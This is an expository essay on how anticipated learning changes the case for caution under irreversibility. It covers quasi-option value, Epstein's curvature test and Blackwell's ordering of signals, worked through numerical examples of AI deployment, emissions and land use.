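# When expecting to learn more justifies less caution now: signing the effect of anticipated learning, with application to AI development

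## Why expected information was first thought to favour caution

Economists who study decisions under uncertainty examine the effect of anticipated learning on people who must decide now how far to go with something risky, and who expect to know more about the danger before they decide again. Examples include a planner who can clear a forest, a government that sets a limit on emissions, and a company that must decide how widely to deploy a new artificial intelligence (AI) system while researchers are still working out how to test it. Economists ask whether the prospect of better information gives such people a reason to go more slowly today or a reason to go faster.

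Someone who expects to learn more soon has a reason to avoid commitments they might come to regret, but they can also correct mistakes sooner, so a bolder start may be reasonable. The early formal work, from 1974, contained only the argument for caution. Later economists found that the answer depends on the structure of the problem. The 1974 argument is still the place to begin, because it is correct on its own assumptions and most of the exceptions come from dropping one of them.

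### The problem in two periods

The standard model has two periods. In the first, the decision-maker chooses an exposure, meaning an amount of the risky activity. This could be hectares cleared, tonnes emitted, or the number of people with access to an AI system. Precaution means choosing less exposure in this first period. Information about the danger then arrives, perhaps a test result or a scientific finding, and the decision-maker chooses again.

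Before the information arrives, the decision-maker holds prior probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the system is safe. Afterwards, they use the evidence to revise these into posterior probabilities. Anticipated learning means expecting, when making the first choice, that this revision will come before the second. Knowing that they will be able to respond to the news can affect the decision-maker's first choice, even though its content comes too late to do so.

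Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, reduces the difference that learning makes to the order of two operations. Write x₁ and x₂ for the choices in the two periods, with 1 for going ahead and 0 for holding back. Let b be the immediate gain from going ahead, v the uncertain payoff in the second period, and E the probability-weighted average. A decision-maker who will learn nothing picks the x₂ with the best average payoff, so the plan is worth

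b·x₁ + max E[v·x₂]

A decision-maker who will learn the truth picks the best x₂ separately for each way the world might be, and only then takes the average:

b·x₁ + E[max v·x₂]

Irreversibility means that anyone who chose x₁ = 1 must also choose x₂ = 1. For them the two expressions are equal, because they have no choice left to maximise over. For someone who chose x₁ = 0, the second expression is at least as large as the first and usually larger.

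### The argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

The original argument was that if nobody can undo a step, information has value only to someone who has not yet taken it. Expecting to learn more therefore raises the value of holding back but does not change the value of going ahead.

Two papers reached this conclusion in the same year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities with uncertain environmental costs. They concluded that in certain important cases the uncertainty lowers an activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, writes that their immediate inspiration was John Krutilla's 1967 plea for the public protection of places of natural beauty. Krutilla was concerned that markets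 give nobody an incentive to provide such places. Arrow and Fisher added a reason to protect them that applies whenever destruction is permanent and society will learn more about what it stands to lose.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He criticised planners' habit of replacing an uncertain future benefit with its expected value and then treating that value as certain. Planners who do this will take irreversible steps more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. Economists took the name "irreversibility effect" from Henry's title. *Option Value and Flexibility*, a 2009 working paper, summarises Arrow, Fisher and Henry as showing that learning always favours the more flexible decision.

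The argument also holds for imperfect information. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves this in a few lines. Suppose that holding back is already the best choice when the decision-maker expects a poor signal. Switching to a better signal, meaning one with which every decision-maker does at least as well, cannot lower the value of holding back. The value of the irreversible step stays the same, because a person who has taken it cannot use either signal. So holding back is still best. Epstein called the result trivial and included it mainly as a contrast to less extreme kinds of irreversibility, where the answer is harder to get.

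### An example with an AI system

Suppose a developer can deploy an AI system now or wait one period. Deploying now brings an immediate gain of 2. In the second period, the system yields 10 if it is safe and −20 if it is harmful, and the developer's prior probability that it is safe is 0.7. Nobody can withdraw the system after release, for example because anyone can download a copy. For simplicity, payoffs count equally in both periods.

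Deploying now is worth 2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 3.

Waiting means giving up the immediate payoff of 2. If the developer learns nothing in the meantime, the second-period payoff still averages 7 − 6 = 1, so the developer will deploy late and get 1 on average. Deploying now gives an average of 2 + 1 = 3, so the developer should deploy now.

If the developer will learn before the second period whether the system is safe, they will deploy it if it is safe and shelve it if it is harmful. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than the 3 from deploying now, so the developer should wait. The danger, payoffs and prior are the same with or without learning, so the expectation of learning is enough to reverse the choice.

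A conventional cost-benefit test would have missed this, because deploying now has a positive expected value of 3 and would pass. Traeger points out in *What's the Option?* that postponing an irreversible project can be best even when its expected net present value is positive.

By waiting for perfect information, the developer avoids a 0.3 chance of losing 20, which is a loss of 6 on average. Going ahead now is therefore justified only if the immediate gain exceeds 6. Dasgupta derives the same threshold in a model of clearing a forest. If the owner can reverse the clearing, any positive immediate gain justifies clearing now, but if the clearing is permanent, the gain must exceed the discounted expected loss in the bad case.

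Most information about AI systems is far from perfect. Suppose that the developer can run a test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the system is safe or harmful. The probability that the system is safe and passes is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the probability that it is harmful and passes is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. After a pass, the posterior probability of harm is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%, and the developer deploys. After a fail, it is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, and the developer does not deploy. Waiting for this test is worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4, which is still more than 3.

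A test with accuracy a makes waiting worth 13a − 6, as long as the developer acts on the verdict. That exceeds 3 only if a is above 9/13, or about 69%. With a weaker test the developer should deploy now, even though the test would provide some information. Below 7/13, about 54%, the test is worthless, because even after a fail the posterior probability of harm stays under one third and the developer would still deploy. The chapter on the subject in the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the same general point, that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance.

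### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the gain from keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", and economists soon disagreed about what the term covered. To clear this up, *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defined it as the value of waiting with information minus the value of waiting without it. In the example with perfect information, quasi-option value is 7 − 1 = 6, whereas the net gain of waiting over deploying is 7 − 3 = 4.

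Their target was an article of 1984 by A. Myrick Freeman, who had taken the net gain for the quasi-option value and concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. It cannot be, since a decision-maker is free to ignore information. The net gain can easily be negative, as the example shows with tests of different quality:

| | No information | Test 60% accurate | Test 80% accurate | Perfect information |
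|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 1 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 7 |
| Quasi-option value | 0 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Net gain from waiting | −2 | −1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |

With the 60% test, the quasi-option value is positive, but deploying now is still right. Arrow and Fisher had allowed for this. They say, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that one then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

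Writers still use "option value" for different quantities. Treich, for example, considers a project that costs 500, returns 200 at once, and later brings either 1,000 or nothing with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, investing now is worth 154.54 and waiting to learn the outcome is worth 227.27. Treich calls the difference, about 73, the option value, but in Fisher and Hanemann's terms it is a net gain.

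Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a correction for people who leave learning out of their calculations. Such a person compares 3 for deploying now with 1 for waiting, and deploys. Subtracting a notional tax of 6 from the value of early deployment changes the comparison to −3 against 1, which gives the right choice. But calculating the tax requires the full analysis, and someone who has done that analysis no longer needs the tax. A developer who has already worked out that waiting is worth 7 would count the same benefit twice by adding another 6 for flexibility. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a product of a well-structured decision analysis, not an input to it.

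### The link to the precautionary principle

The argument later gained a political counterpart in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. France's Barnier law of February 1995 adopted wording that Treich considers nearly equivalent, but added that the measures should be proportionate and have an acceptable economic cost.

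Neither text mentions option values. Economists made that connection by reading the principle as a claim about timing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) interpret it to mean that scientific progress does not justify delaying prevention, and ask when such a rule is optimal. Treich distinguishes prevention, which manages a risk with fixed probabilities, from precaution, which he defines as a prudent and temporary measure taken while scientific knowledge is incomplete. His example is the ozone layer. The international community knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but signed the Montreal Protocol only in 1987. Treich concedes that cutting emissions would probably have failed a standard cost-benefit analysis in 1974, because the chance of a catastrophe looked small and the costs were large. He objects, however, that such an analysis omits both the irreversibility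 of the damage and the prospect of learning more.

The 1974 argument only partly supports the principle. It gives a reason to delay an irreversible step, which favours early prevention when prevention means not taking that step, such as leaving a forest standing or an AI system unreleased. When a preventive measure is itself hard to reverse, the same reasoning can count against it.

### What the result depends on

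The example gives a clear answer because it assumes an all-or-nothing choice, full irreversibility, risk neutrality, information that arrives whatever the developer does, and a single decision-maker who will act on that information. Any of these assumptions can fail in a realistic model, which can change the sign of the effect.

Developers can usually choose how widely to release a system, whether to a thousand users or to ten million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when the amount of development can vary continuously. The short proof above no longer applies, because a developer with a partial deployment can still respond to new information. Epstein supplied a more general test for such cases, which can favour either more or less caution now.

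Risk neutrality matters less when the choice is all-or-nothing, because Epstein's proof holds for any attitude to risk. It matters a good deal when the decision-maker can choose how much risk to take, because someone who dislikes risk may respond to the prospect of safer choices later by taking either more or less risk today.

If the developer could withdraw the system without loss, deploying now and withdrawing on bad news would be worth 2 + 7 = 9, while waiting would still be worth 7. Learning would then no longer give the developer a reason to hold back. Deploying now would still be better than waiting if withdrawal caused a loss of less than about 6.7, because the developer would withdraw only three times in ten.

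The example also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the developer deploys. If only real use can reveal whether the system is harmful, the developer learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 1 again and deploying now is best. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger when information comes only from development. But they doubted that this was common in environmental decisions, where they thought separate research usually answered the questions that mattered.

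Finally, learning that a system is harmful helps only if someone acts on it. A developer may release the system anyway, under pressure from investors or because a rival is about to release something similar. If q is the probability that the developer shelves a harmful system, waiting with perfect information is worth 1 + 6q, which exceeds 3 only when q is above one third.

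## Set up the comparison and apply Epstein's test

Epstein's test covers partial deployments, which the short proof for all-or-nothing choices does not. It uses the marginal value of exposure, which is the change in the best attainable second-period value when first-period exposure rises by one unit. The test is easy to state and prove, but it applies only to a narrow question. Modellers who compare the wrong pair of cases will get a sign that has little to do with learning.

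### Two worlds with the same prior

The right comparison is between two worlds that differ only in how much the signal arriving between the first and second choices will reveal. The decision-maker has the same prior, payoffs and options in both. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) describes two such economies, in which the risk is the same and "only the experts differ". In Epstein's model, information also arrives as time passes, and the decision-maker's choice of exposure does not affect how much arrives.

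Suppose a developer chooses the share x of its customers who get a new AI system in the first period, at a setup cost of 5x². As before, the second-period payoffs are 10 and −20 and the prior probability of harm is 0.3, but the payoffs are now per unit of exposure. The developer can withdraw the system without loss but has no time to add customers.

If the developer will learn nothing, a unit of exposure is worth 1 on average. Adding a unit also subtracts 10x from the payoff, where x is the current exposure, so the best exposure is 0.1. If the developer will learn before the second period whether the system is safe, they will keep it running only if it is. A unit is then worth 7, so anticipated learning raises the best exposure to 0.7.

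Other comparisons are easy to mistake for this one. A developer who knew the truth from the start would choose an exposure of 1 for a safe system and 0 for a harmful one. Comparing those figures with 0.7 measures the effect of being uncertain at the first choice, which later information cannot remove. Modellers make a similar mistake when they compare a run with risk and learning to a run in which the average payoff is certain, because the runs differ in both respects. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, treat uncertainty and learning separately and conclude that neither is a general argument for raising or reducing emissions today.

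It is also a mistake to treat earlier information like a smaller prior risk. Bringing the information forward raised exposure, but reducing the risk lowers it, even though both leave less uncertainty at the second choice and anyone who dislikes risk would welcome either. Suppose the system yields 4 if safe and −6 if harmful, which is a smaller risk with the same average of 1. A developer who will learn the truth would then value a unit at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and choose an exposure of 0.28 instead of 0.7.

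Epstein found the same split in a model of a firm that orders capital before it knows the price of its product and hires labour after seeing a signal about that price. When the value of extra capital is convex in the price, meaning that it rises faster as the price increases, better information makes the firm order more capital. In this case, a less variable price makes the firm order less if it will know the price before hiring, but makes no difference if it will learn nothing, because then only the average price matters. Epstein concluded that the effects of better information and lower variability have no general relationship.

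People also confuse expecting news with receiving bad news. A failed safety test is a reason to withdraw a system, but the prospect of a test is not by itself a reason for caution, since the system may pass. If a developer revises beliefs by the rules of probability, their current estimate of the danger equals the average of the estimates they would hold after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each. A developer who expects the evidence, on balance, to raise their estimate should therefore raise it today, whether or not any evidence is coming.

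### Which signal is more informative

The comparison needs a definition of better information that does not depend on who uses it. The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard one in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of available actions, its user can attain any pattern of expected losses that the other experiment allows. He credits the idea to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

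QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the ordering through "garbling", which means adding random noise to a signal. Someone with the better signal can always imitate the poorer one by throwing information away. For example, reversing the 80% accurate test's verdict at random one time in three gives a result that is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, so the 80% test is more informative than a 60% test. No amount of noise turns the 60% test into the 80% one. Blackwell proved in 1951 that the two descriptions agree when there are only two possible states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) dropped a further restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

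For Epstein's test, it is useful to state the ordering in terms of posteriors. If the prior probability of harm is 30%, the developer's posterior is about 22% or 39% after the 60% test, 10% or 63% after the 80% test, and 0 or 100% with perfect information. Weighted by the probability of each result, the posteriors average 30% in every case, but they lie further apart as the information improves.

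A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, so that the average of its values at two points is at least its value at the average point. Spreading out the posteriors therefore raises the expectation of any convex function of beliefs or leaves it unchanged. It never raises the expectation of a concave function, whose graph bends downwards, and it does not change the expectation of a linear function. One signal is more informative than another exactly when it gives every convex function of beliefs at least as high an expectation.

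Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Suppose one audit flags half of all harmful systems and no safe ones, while another certifies half of all safe systems and no harmful ones. Only the first can prove that a system is harmful, and only the second can prove that one is safe, so neither ranks above the other. Epstein's test therefore doesn't determine how a developer should respond to news that one audit will replace the other.

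### The test and its proof

Write z for the unknown state of the world, x for first-period exposure, x₂ for the second choice, and q for the beliefs held when making it. The best attainable second-period value is

J(x, q) = max E[U(x, x₂, z)]

where U is the second-period payoff, the average uses the probabilities in q, and the maximum is over whatever options x leaves open. If B(x) is the first-period net gain, the decision-maker chooses x to maximise

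B(x) + E[J(x, q)]

where the average now runs over the posteriors that the signal may produce. Epstein puts the first-period gain inside U. Keeping it separate changes nothing here, because it does not depend on beliefs. J_x(x, q) is the marginal value of exposure to someone who holds beliefs q.

Epstein assumes that J is concave in x, so that each extra unit of exposure adds no more than the one before, and that there is a single best choice. Let x* be the best exposure with the better signal. At that point another small unit neither gains nor loses:

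B′(x*) + E[J_x(x*, q)] = 0

Now keep exposure at x* and switch to a poorer signal, with posteriors q′. These are less spread out. If J_x is convex in beliefs, its expectation cannot be higher than before, so

B′(x*) + E[J_x(x*, q′)] ≤ 0

With the poorer signal, the last unit of exposure at x* has a net value of zero or less, so the best exposure is x* or less. Therefore, if J_x is convex in beliefs, more information raises first-period exposure or leaves it unchanged. If J_x is concave, the inequality reverses, and more information lowers exposure or leaves it unchanged. If J_x is neither, Epstein shows that there are two signals, both poorer than a third, one of which leads to more exposure than the third and the other to less.

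To apply the test, a modeller solves the second-period problem for each belief, works out what one more unit of exposure would be worth, and looks at how that value bends as beliefs change. In the example above, write h for the probability of harm. The developer keeps the system running when 10 − 30h is positive and otherwise withdraws it, so

J_x = max(0, 10 − 30h)

The graph falls in a straight line until h reaches one third and is flat after that. It is convex, so every improvement in the signal either raises exposure or leaves it unchanged. Tests below about 54% accuracy, which were worthless in the earlier example, leave exposure unchanged because all their posteriors fall on the same straight part of the graph.

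### What the curvature means

A convex J_x means that news is worth more to someone with greater exposure. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer 2022) proves the general version, that information is worth more in one decision problem than in another, for every signal and every prior, exactly when the first problem's value function minus the second's is convex in beliefs. A value function gives the best expected payoff at each belief. In Epstein's test, the two problems are the second-period choices of a developer with high exposure and one with low exposure. If news is worth more to the developer with high exposure, the prospect of better news is a reason to have high exposure.

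The permanent release discussed earlier works the other way. Suppose the developer can never withdraw the system from customers who have it, but can add the remaining customers later at no extra cost. A unit released early is worth 10 − 30h, whatever that turns out to be. A unit held back is worth max(0, 10 − 30h). The difference is

J_x = min(0, 10 − 30h)

which is concave. Early exposure now costs the developer the chance to use the news. If the first-period gain is 10x − 5x², the best exposure falls as the signal improves:

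| | No information | Test 60% accurate | Test 80% accurate | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free withdrawal, no late additions: average J_x | 1 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 7 |
| Best exposure | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| Permanent release, free late additions: average J_x | 0 | −0.8 | −3.4 | −6 |
| Best exposure | 1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.4 |

For the permanent release, the average J_x is the negative of the quasi-option value from the all-or-nothing example, so each unit released early forfeits that value.

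*Option Value and Flexibility* explains the curvature by how serious later mistakes would be. Someone who expects to be well informed also expects to make fewer mistakes in the second period, so they can accept a first choice that makes those mistakes more serious. With free withdrawal, a wide deployment raises the stakes of the later decision to continue or stop, so learning favours it. With a permanent release, the only decision left concerns the customers still held back, and a wide deployment lowers the stakes by leaving fewer of them. "Keep your options open" is therefore an unreliable summary of the theory, because learning may favour a first choice that makes a wrong decision later more serious.

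### When learning changes nothing now

If J_x is linear in beliefs, its expectation is the same for every signal, so anticipated learning does not affect the first choice. In the best-known case, benefits are quadratic and damage is quadratic in the sum of an accumulated stock and an unknown amount.

Suppose a country emits x₁ and then x₂. Each period's emissions bring a benefit of 10x − x²/2, and the damage is half the square of x₁ + x₂ + z, where z is an unknown contribution from elsewhere. Let m be the average of z under the beliefs held at the second choice. The best second choice is

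x₂ = (10 − x₁ − m)/2

and one more unit of x₁ changes the second-period value by the average of −(x₁ + x₂ + z), which works out as

J_x = −(10 + x₁ + m)/2

An average weights each possible value by its probability, so m is linear in beliefs, and so is J_x.

If z is equally likely to be 2 or 6, its prior average is 4 and the best first-period emission is 2, whether or not the country will learn z. The country then emits 3 if it learns that z is 2, 1 if it learns that z is 6, and 2 again if it learns nothing. Learning z raises the expected payoff by 1 whatever the level of x₁, so it gives no reason to change x₁.

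Economists call this property certainty equivalence, because the planner can make the first choice as if the unknown were certain to equal its average. Gollier and colleagues trace it to Herbert Simon's 1956 work and add that Edmond Malinvaud extended it in 1969 beyond quadratic objectives, though only for small risks. The property fails if the unknown multiplies the damage instead of adding to the stock, or if the planner would want second-period emissions below zero after bad news. If a quadratic model of this kind shows no effect from learning, that result comes from the quadratic form, and the modeller should try another form before drawing a conclusion about policy.

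*Option Value and Flexibility* gives a less obvious case in which expecting to learn has no effect. An investor buys a portfolio, receives news, and then rebalances at a cost that depends only on the size of the trades. Expecting news gives the investor no reason to hold more cash at the start, however high the trading costs are. An extra unit of an asset bought at the start adds its expected return, which is linear in beliefs, and doesn't change the best later trades. Expecting news gives a reason to hold more cash only when there are limits on how much of an asset the investor can hold.

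### When J_x bends both ways

Epstein's test is inconclusive for many realistic problems because J_x is convex over some beliefs and concave over others. This happens when early exposure prepares the developer for an option that is useful only while they are still uncertain.

Suppose that in the second period the developer can either shelve the system or release it in full, which is worth 10 if the system is safe and −20 if it is harmful. A first-period pilot with a share x of customers adds a third option for that share, a restricted version worth 4 if the system is safe and −2 if it is harmful. The restricted version is the best of the three only when the probability of harm is between one quarter and two thirds. J_x is zero outside that range and positive inside it, so it bends up, then down, then up again as the probability of harm rises.

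Let the prior probability of harm be 0.2. With no information, the developer will make a full release, so the pilot adds nothing. An 80% accurate test fails with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and after a fail the probability of harm is 0.5. The restricted version is then worth 1 and the full release −5, so the developer chooses the restricted version, and J_x averages 0.32 × 1 = 0.32. With perfect information, the developer will either release fully or shelve, and the average J_x returns to zero. The best pilot size therefore rises when the developer goes from no test to an 80% accurate one, then falls when the information becomes perfect.

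Whitmeyer gives a medical example with the same structure. A doctor can either leave an injured hand alone or put it in a cast. If the doctor is equally inclined toward each, any information helps. Adding an intermediate treatment that suits uncertain cases makes small pieces of information worthless, because that treatment remains best whatever the doctor learns from them. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, never makes information less valuable.

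The effect can still have a definite sign in a particular case when Epstein's test fails, and failing the test does not show that the sign is reversed. The test covers all signals at once, whereas a developer usually expects one particular audit or research result. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, stress that the curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary for a given comparison. Gollier and colleagues restrict the kind of risk, for example to two possible levels of damage, and get definite signs in a model that fails the general test.

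*Option Value and Flexibility* shows that the general test is hard to pass. Among smooth payoff functions, only a narrow class gives the same sign for every signal and every prior, and a small change to a function in that class will usually take it out. All the classical models in the literature use functions from this class. They give clear answers partly because economists chose convenient functions, so they are weak evidence that a more detailed model of AI deployment would give an equally clear answer.

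A modeller who knows which signal is coming doesn't need the general test. They can find the best exposure with no learning, calculate J_x at that exposure for each posterior the signal could produce, and average the results, weighting each by its probability. If the average is higher than J_x at the prior, anticipating that signal justifies more exposure, and if it is lower, less. Like Epstein's proof, this method assumes that each extra unit of exposure is worth less than the last. The calculation has to be repeated if the expected signal changes.

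## Check what cannot be undone: the risky step, the precaution, or both

In many models, whether anticipated learning calls for more or less caution now depends on what the decision-maker cannot undo. In the simplest of these, today's choice affects later payoffs only by ruling out some later choices, and anticipated learning favours doing less of whatever is irreversible. It therefore favours more caution if the risky step is irreversible, but less if the precaution is.

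### Farmland and highways

Epstein describes a planner who has one unit of farmland and decides how much of it to pave for highways. Before the second period, the planner receives information about how valuable farms and highways will be, and can then pave more land but cannot turn highways back into farmland. Each period's payoff depends only on how the land is used in that period, so the first choice affects the second period only by limiting how much farmland is available.

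Let x be the amount of farmland the planner keeps in the first period. If the planner later wants less than x, an extra unit kept has no later value, because the planner will pave it. If the planner later wants more than x, the extra unit is worth the average gain from having it, given the planner's beliefs at the time. The marginal value of preserved land is therefore

J_x = max(0, average second-period gain from one more unit of farmland)

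The average gain is linear in beliefs, and the larger of zero and a linear function is convex. Epstein's test therefore implies that better information makes the planner keep the same amount of farmland or more.

For example, suppose the ideal share of farmland is 10% in the first period and either 0 or 100%, with equal probability, in the second. Each period's loss is half the square of the gap between the actual share and the ideal one. If x is the actual share and m is the probability that the second-period ideal will be 100%, a small increase in farmland reduces the average second-period loss by m − x per unit.

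A planner who will learn nothing keeps 30% of the land. Keeping slightly more would lose 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per unit in the first period and gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the second. A planner who will learn the truth keeps 40%, where the first-period loss from keeping slightly more is 0.3 per unit. The extra land is useful half the time, with a gain of 0.6 when it is, so the average gain is also 0.3.

If the planner could turn highways back into farmland, they would keep 10% in the first period whether or not they expected to learn. The payoffs are quadratic, as in the earlier emissions example where learning had no effect, so learning matters here only because later choices are limited.

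Even so, weak information has no effect. If a test of the second-period ideal is at most 70% accurate, the planner still keeps 30%, because they would want at least that much farmland after either result. With an 80% accurate test, they keep a third. Epstein shows that merging two messages changes the first choice only if the planner would pave more land after one but not the other. Learning therefore has no effect if the planner would regret the lost farmland after every possible message, or after none of them.

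The result also requires payoffs that simply add up across periods. Damage that accumulates breaks this condition.

### Precaution that cannot be recovered

Epstein applies the same mathematics to a producer who can order equipment now at a low price, or later at a higher price after learning more about the market. Orders cannot be cancelled. If the producer would have bought another unit later anyway, ordering it early saves the later price. If the producer turns out to have too much equipment, the unit is worth only the profit it adds. The marginal value of an early order is the smaller of these two amounts. This value is concave in the producer's beliefs, so better information makes the first order smaller.

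If the equipment is protective, this result favours less precaution now. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, raises this possibility for pollution. A government may want to limit emissions more today in case the damage proves irreversible. But it may also want to spend less on pollution control, because it cannot recover that money if the danger turns out to be small.

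Suppose a developer can spend 5 to build a secure facility for running an AI system. The facility prevents damage worth 1 in the first period. In the second, it prevents damage worth 20 if the system is harmful and none if the system is safe. The prior probability that the system is harmful is 0.3.

Building the precaution now is worth −5 + 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 2. If the developer will learn nothing, waiting and building it later is worth −5 + 6 = 1, so they should build now. If they will learn the truth before the second period, they can wait, then build only if the system turns out to be harmful. This is worth 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 4.5, so they should wait. Expecting to learn means the developer should take no precaution in the first period, although the danger is the same.

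This happens because the cost is sunk. If the developer could sell the facility for the full 5 after learning that the system is safe, building now would be worth 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5, which is more than waiting. Building now is the better choice at any resale price above about 3.6.

The cost of acting late matters too. If the facility would cost 15 in the second period, for example because the developer would have to rebuild systems already in use, waiting for the truth would be worth only 0.3 × (20 − 15) = 1.5. The developer should then build now, because learning still adds to the value of waiting but not by enough. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility generally favours smaller environmental policies than a short-sighted planner would choose, with exceptions when costs change over time. If adding to an investment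 later carries a fixed cost, the best policy may be larger, smaller or the same size.

### What to treat as irreversible in an AI model

Some risky steps in AI, like paving farmland, cannot be undone. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies that other people have made. A developer who has lost control of a system cannot shut it down. In a formal model of such steps, exposure to the risk can rise in the second period but cannot fall.

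Precaution can also cause permanent losses, since users may never recover the benefits they forgo during a pause in deployment. These losses alone do not make the pause irreversible in the relevant sense. If the developer can lift the pause next period, the forgone benefits belong in the first-period payoff, which they reduce by the same amount with or without learning.

The pause becomes a sunk precaution when it commits the developer to future losses. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, treats even future expenses as a sunk cost if adopting a policy commits society to paying them. By that standard, a binding five-year moratorium is a sunk cost, unlike a pause that the developer can end at any time, which is a running cost.

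Similarly, if a strict licensing law would be hard to repeal after reassuring evidence, the prospect of that evidence is a reason to hesitate before passing the law. The reason is weaker if the law expires unless the legislature renews it. In the model in Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave more flexibility.

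A developer that holds back may also lose its lead and be unable to deploy as widely later. The earlier example in which learning favoured exposure was an extreme version of this, because exposure could be freely withdrawn but not added later.

The sign therefore depends on which moves the developer can make later. The table uses the earlier payoffs of 10 per unit if the system is safe and −20 if it is harmful, with a prior probability of harm of 0.3.

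| Second-period options | Average J_x, no information | Average J_x, perfect information | Effect of learning on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free withdrawal, free late additions | 0 | 0 | None |
| Free withdrawal, no late additions | 1 | 7 | Raises it |
| No withdrawal, free late additions | 0 | −6 | Lowers it |
| No withdrawal, no late additions | 1 | 1 | None |

In the last case, nothing can be undone, yet learning does not affect the first choice, because whatever the developer chooses now, they will be unable to use what they learn.

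Assuming that only the risky step is irreversible, or that only the precaution is, settles the sign of the effect of anticipated learning before any calculation. Either assumption needs an argument, because legislatures do repeal laws and companies do catch up with rivals.

### When withdrawal is possible but costly

Most deployments can be withdrawn, but only at some loss. For example, customers may have built products on a system, and the developer would then have to compensate them for withdrawing it.

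Suppose withdrawal costs 5 per unit and the developer can deploy held-back units later at no extra cost. As before, h is the probability of harm. In the second period, the developer can keep a deployed unit running or pay to withdraw it, so that unit is worth the larger of 10 − 30h and −5. A unit held back is worth the larger of 10 − 30h and 0. The average difference between these two values is the threshold that the first-period gain must reach to justify deploying a unit early, so a higher threshold means more caution.

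| | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.4 | Prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal costs 5, no learning | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Withdrawal costs 5, perfect learning | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| No withdrawal, no learning | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| No withdrawal, perfect learning | 6 | 8 | 12 |

At a prior of 0.3, a developer who will learn nothing will run the system in the second period whether or not they deployed it early. Early deployment causes no later loss, so any positive gain justifies it. A developer who will learn the truth would lose 5 by withdrawing a harmful system they had deployed early, and would avoid that loss by waiting. The gain from early deployment must therefore exceed 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

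At a prior of 0.6, the system is too dangerous to keep running without further information. A developer who will learn nothing is certain to withdraw it, so early deployment must bring a gain of at least 5 to offset the loss from withdrawal. A developer who will learn the truth will withdraw it only if it is harmful, so the threshold falls to 0.6 × 5 = 3.

Learning therefore favours caution when the prior is below 0.4 and exposure when it is above 0.4. If the first-period gain is 10x − 5x², as in the earlier permanent-release example, learning lowers the best exposure from 1 to 0.85 at a prior of 0.3 and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 at a prior of 0.6.

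Learning encourages deployment of the more dangerous system because information adds most to the value of being able to withdraw when the developer would otherwise withdraw without knowing whether the system is safe. At a prior of 0.6, a developer who has deployed and learns nothing loses 5 by withdrawing and gives up a possible 10. If the system is safe, good news leaves them 15 better off, which is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 on average. A developer who held back can deploy after good news, but this is worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.

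At a prior of 0.3, the news is worth more to the developer who has waited. Without it, both developers would run the system in the second period, so its value to each is that it may prevent a loss of 20. The developer who has waited can avoid the whole loss, so the news is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. The one who has deployed loses 5 in avoiding it and saves only 15, so the news is worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5.

Without the option to withdraw, the original argument from quasi-option value applies. The threshold is 20h with perfect learning and the larger of 0 and 30h − 10 without learning. The threshold with learning is higher at every prior strictly between 0 and 1, so learning always favours caution.

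More generally, let k be the withdrawal cost per unit. If k is between 0 and 20, the effect of learning changes sign at a prior of 10/(30 − k). This prior is 0.5 when k is 10 and approaches 1 as k approaches 20, so learning favours exposure over a smaller range of priors as k rises. If k is 20 or more, the developer never gains by withdrawing, so the case is the same as a permanent release. As k approaches 0, the prior at which the sign changes approaches one third, but the effect of learning becomes too small to matter.

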